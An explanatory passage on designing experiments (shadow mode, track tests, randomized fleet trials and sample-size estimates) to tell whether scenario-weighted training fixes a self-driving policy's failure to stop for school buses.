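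A driving policy can become safer without a change in its crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus defect, so a curriculum that eliminated those violations would have removed a serious risk to children but left the fleet's crash rate unchanged.

### A comparison that could answer the question

A developer could train two policies with the same network, starting data and number of training steps, and change only the mix of scenarios. One mix would include stopped school buses at their natural frequency, and the other would include them more often. Because training runs vary by chance, the developer should train each version several times.

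Both policies could then run in shadow mode, receiving a car's live sensor data and producing driving commands that the car does not carry out, while a third, approved policy drives. The two candidates would therefore encounter the same buses, roads and weather through the same sensors, and remote assistance could not correct either one's mistakes.

Shadow mode is unusually well suited to testing for the school bus defect. If the shadow policy commands the car to move off while the real car is waiting beside a bus, the policy is clearly wrong. Shadow mode is much less informative about merges because, although it uses real traffic and real images, it is an open-loop test, in which the policy's commands do not control the car.

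Closed-loop evidence requires both candidate policies to drive. On a track, each could approach the same bus many times, with dummies in place of children, while testers vary the lighting, road layout and behaviour of other cars. If both pass, the developer could assign them at random to vehicles in the same cities during the same weeks, with identical maps, weather limits and rules for remote assistance. The remote assistants should not know which policy a vehicle is running.

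Waymo's staged installation in November 2025 came close to such an experiment, because for 12 days some cars had the fix and others did not. If the order of installation was unrelated to where the cars drove, comparing violations per bus encounter in the two groups would estimate the effect of the whole update. It would not isolate the effect of training, because the update combined several changes. Twelve days may also have been too short to collect enough data. If the failure rate were one in 1,000 encounters, detecting a halving would take about 47,000 encounters per version.

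At 3,000 encounters a week, a fleet split between two versions would need about seven months. Shadow mode would need at most about four months, since both versions can process every encounter. A policy could avoid passing school buses illegally by stopping too often or waiting too long, so the developer should also count how often each policy stops for a parked bus with its lights off, brakes without cause or fails to move after the stop arm retracts.
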